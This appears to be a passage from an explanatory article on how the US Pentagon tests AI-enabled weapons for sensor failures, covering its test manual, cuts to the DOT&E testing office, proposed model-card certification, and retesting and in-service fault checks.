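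The manual gives robustness against adversarial inputs (data an enemy has altered to cause a wrong answer) as an example of what tests of an AI model should evaluate. Live-fire tests must include techniques for attacking AI, such as evasion, and must consider sensing as one possible route of attack. Oktenli's Modern War Institute article says the manual directs tests to include cognitive electronic attack, which uses AI to adapt the interference, but the manual mentions it only as an example.

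Two of its less prominent provisions would help with sensor failure. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, which includes new kinds of examples and can include erroneous inputs. This stops a company from training its recogniser on the pictures of muddy lenses that the testers will use. Testers must also evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, which is close to asking the crew which inputs are working.

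The manual doesn't set a minimum number of simultaneous faults, a number of trials or a limit on detection time, and it doesn't require a record of permissions. A programme could test one failed camera in a few simulated runs and claim to have explored degraded states. Fixed numbers would be hard to set for everything from a small drone to a warship, but the manual could have required each programme to state and justify its own. Until test procedures for them mature, the manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (software that learns by trial and error), which include some of the software whose failures are hardest to predict.

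The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools for testing AI as still emerging, and comprehensive testing as challenging for many AI components.

### American test capacity since 2025

The manual came from the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently assesses for the Pentagon whether weapons work before they reach troops. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes his reason, that the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons.

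GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows the effect. The office had 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The number of weapons programmes under its oversight fell from 265 to 173 within a year. (Press reports give other starting figures for the staff, probably because some count filled posts or include military personnel.)

According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), some programmes came off the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, so not every removal meant less scrutiny. But the remaining staff told GAO that they lacked expertise in overseeing electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing. The office also lost its directorate for emerging technologies, and it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to fielding.

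GAO reports a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify any that had. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that the testing office continued to ensure adequate testing. Fiscal year 2025 began in October 2024, so about two-thirds of it came before the cuts, and the statement is weak evidence about what the smaller office can do.

Hegseth acknowledged the trade-off in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A soldier without a working defence against drones is in danger today, and months of testing prolong that danger. The argument for speed is weaker for a weapon that may attack the wrong people when an input fails, because fielding it sooner shifts the risk onto friendly crews and civilians.

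The Pentagon's newer plans rely heavily on field results. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October 2026 letter about Project Agincourt, a programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. According to the letter, competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems survive. Combat exposes sensors to jamming and dirt that few test ranges can match, but nobody controls when a fault begins, and investigators may never learn what the weapon hit. If a drone flies 1,000 missions and meets jamming on 50 of them, a clean record on those 50 can't put the upper bound on its failure rate under jamming any lower than 6%, even if someone has checked every strike.

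### Certification before purchase

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which proposed the five-second minimum for human decisions, wants Congress to make companies prove, before the Pentagon awards them a contract, that their AI systems meet standards for robustness, human oversight, verification, explainability and privacy. A document called a model card would record each system's training data and its gaps, the conditions in which the system has passed its tests, the conditions expected to degrade it, its known failure modes, and the uses for which it isn't certified.

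The manual already requires test strategies to include model cards, which describe a model's capabilities and limitations. The proposal would make the cards a legal condition of purchase and require them to list unsuitable uses. That list could be valuable. The group gives the example of Maven, a Pentagon program that finds objects in aerial images. Its early training pictures came from American operations in Afghanistan, and it was of little use for following refugees in Ukraine until the developers added satellite images of that country. A card marked "not certified for European terrain" would have warned users.

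Cost is a serious objection, because a small company would have to pay for the tests before it knew whether it had a customer. Most such companies also can't get access to a realistic test range. The final sensors may not exist yet either, so the certificate could apply to a different weapon from the one troops receive. Certification in two stages would reduce both problems. The first stage would test the system with simulated faults before the contract. The second would consist of bench and range trials before fielding, paid for by the government.

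The secrecy objection is that a list of conditions in which a weapon fails would help an enemy. The Pentagon has made a similar argument about its test reports. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that DOT&E put its public collection behind a login for department personnel, and that an official cited the danger of adversaries using AI to profile American weaknesses. Two senior Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, replied that publication helps get critical defects fixed before they harm troops.

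Secrecy is a reason to restrict who reads a model card, but not to leave it unwritten. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the cards to inform programme managers, operators and Congress, all of whom can handle classified documents. If the cards are secret, outside researchers can't check their claims, and a company and its customer may both prefer a flattering card. An independent test office could check the claims instead if it had enough staff.

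Slowness is a stronger objection to live trials than to certification. A simulator can run the basic set of faults over a weekend, although building and checking the simulator takes much longer. The group says the process isn't meant to let technology companies constrain military operations. The group doesn't explain how certification would work for a drone whose software changes every two weeks. A card written at the start may be wrong by the third update.

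### Retesting and checks in service

A small change to the software can affect most of the test results. If engineers update the battery's camera recogniser, they have to repeat more than the tests with a faulty camera. The recogniser runs whenever the camera is sending pictures, which is the case in 42 of the 51 combinations, and the new version also has to handle losing the camera in the other nine.

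In differential testing, which the manual lists among its methods, engineers feed the same recorded inputs to the old and new versions of the system and look for differences. If the two disagree in 400 of 153,000 runs, people can review just those 400. But once the new version steers or fires differently, the rest of the recording no longer matches what its sensors would have received. The method also can't find mistakes that both versions make.

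Old results with damaged pictures shouldn't carry over after a learned recogniser is retrained. The manual notes that the same training data can produce different models on different training runs, so the retrained recogniser may respond differently to mud even if its design and average accuracy are the same.

Changes in procedure also need testing. After the Tornado shootdown, the Army told Patriot crews to keep launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Americans for Responsible Innovation, citing a study by John Hawley, reports that before the F/A-18 shootdown a tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready" only as a preparation, but this automatically started the engagement. An exercise with a false missile track and disabled launchers could have shown that the precaution depended on the director remembering how the software worked.

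Under the manual, programme managers must set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding, and test strategies must identify what to re-evaluate when sensors, data feeds or threats change. Plans must include monitoring, and testers must support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if the system performs poorly. Returning to an earlier version is quick but brings back the faults that the update corrected.

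Crews can inject simple faults while the system is in service, with the launchers disabled and no threat nearby. At the start of a watch, an operator could block the IFF input for a few seconds and confirm that the warning appears, the affected tracks change and the permission to fire ends. If 60 batteries did this once a day, they would complete 3,000 checks in 50 days, on equipment with the wear and dirt of normal use. Engineers would learn little about wrongful attacks from the results, but they would learn how often the alarms fail. Each battery also needs a recorder that runs all the time, which Patriot lacked in 1991, so that engineers can study unplanned faults.

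Such monitoring is not yet routine. In a review of October 14, 2026, described in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO asked officials from ten military AI projects whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and three didn't know. The share may not be typical, since more than 300 projects are under way and some of the ten were at an early stage. But engineers have to build in recorders and test inputs before a weapon reaches its crews, and adding them later means another round of tests.
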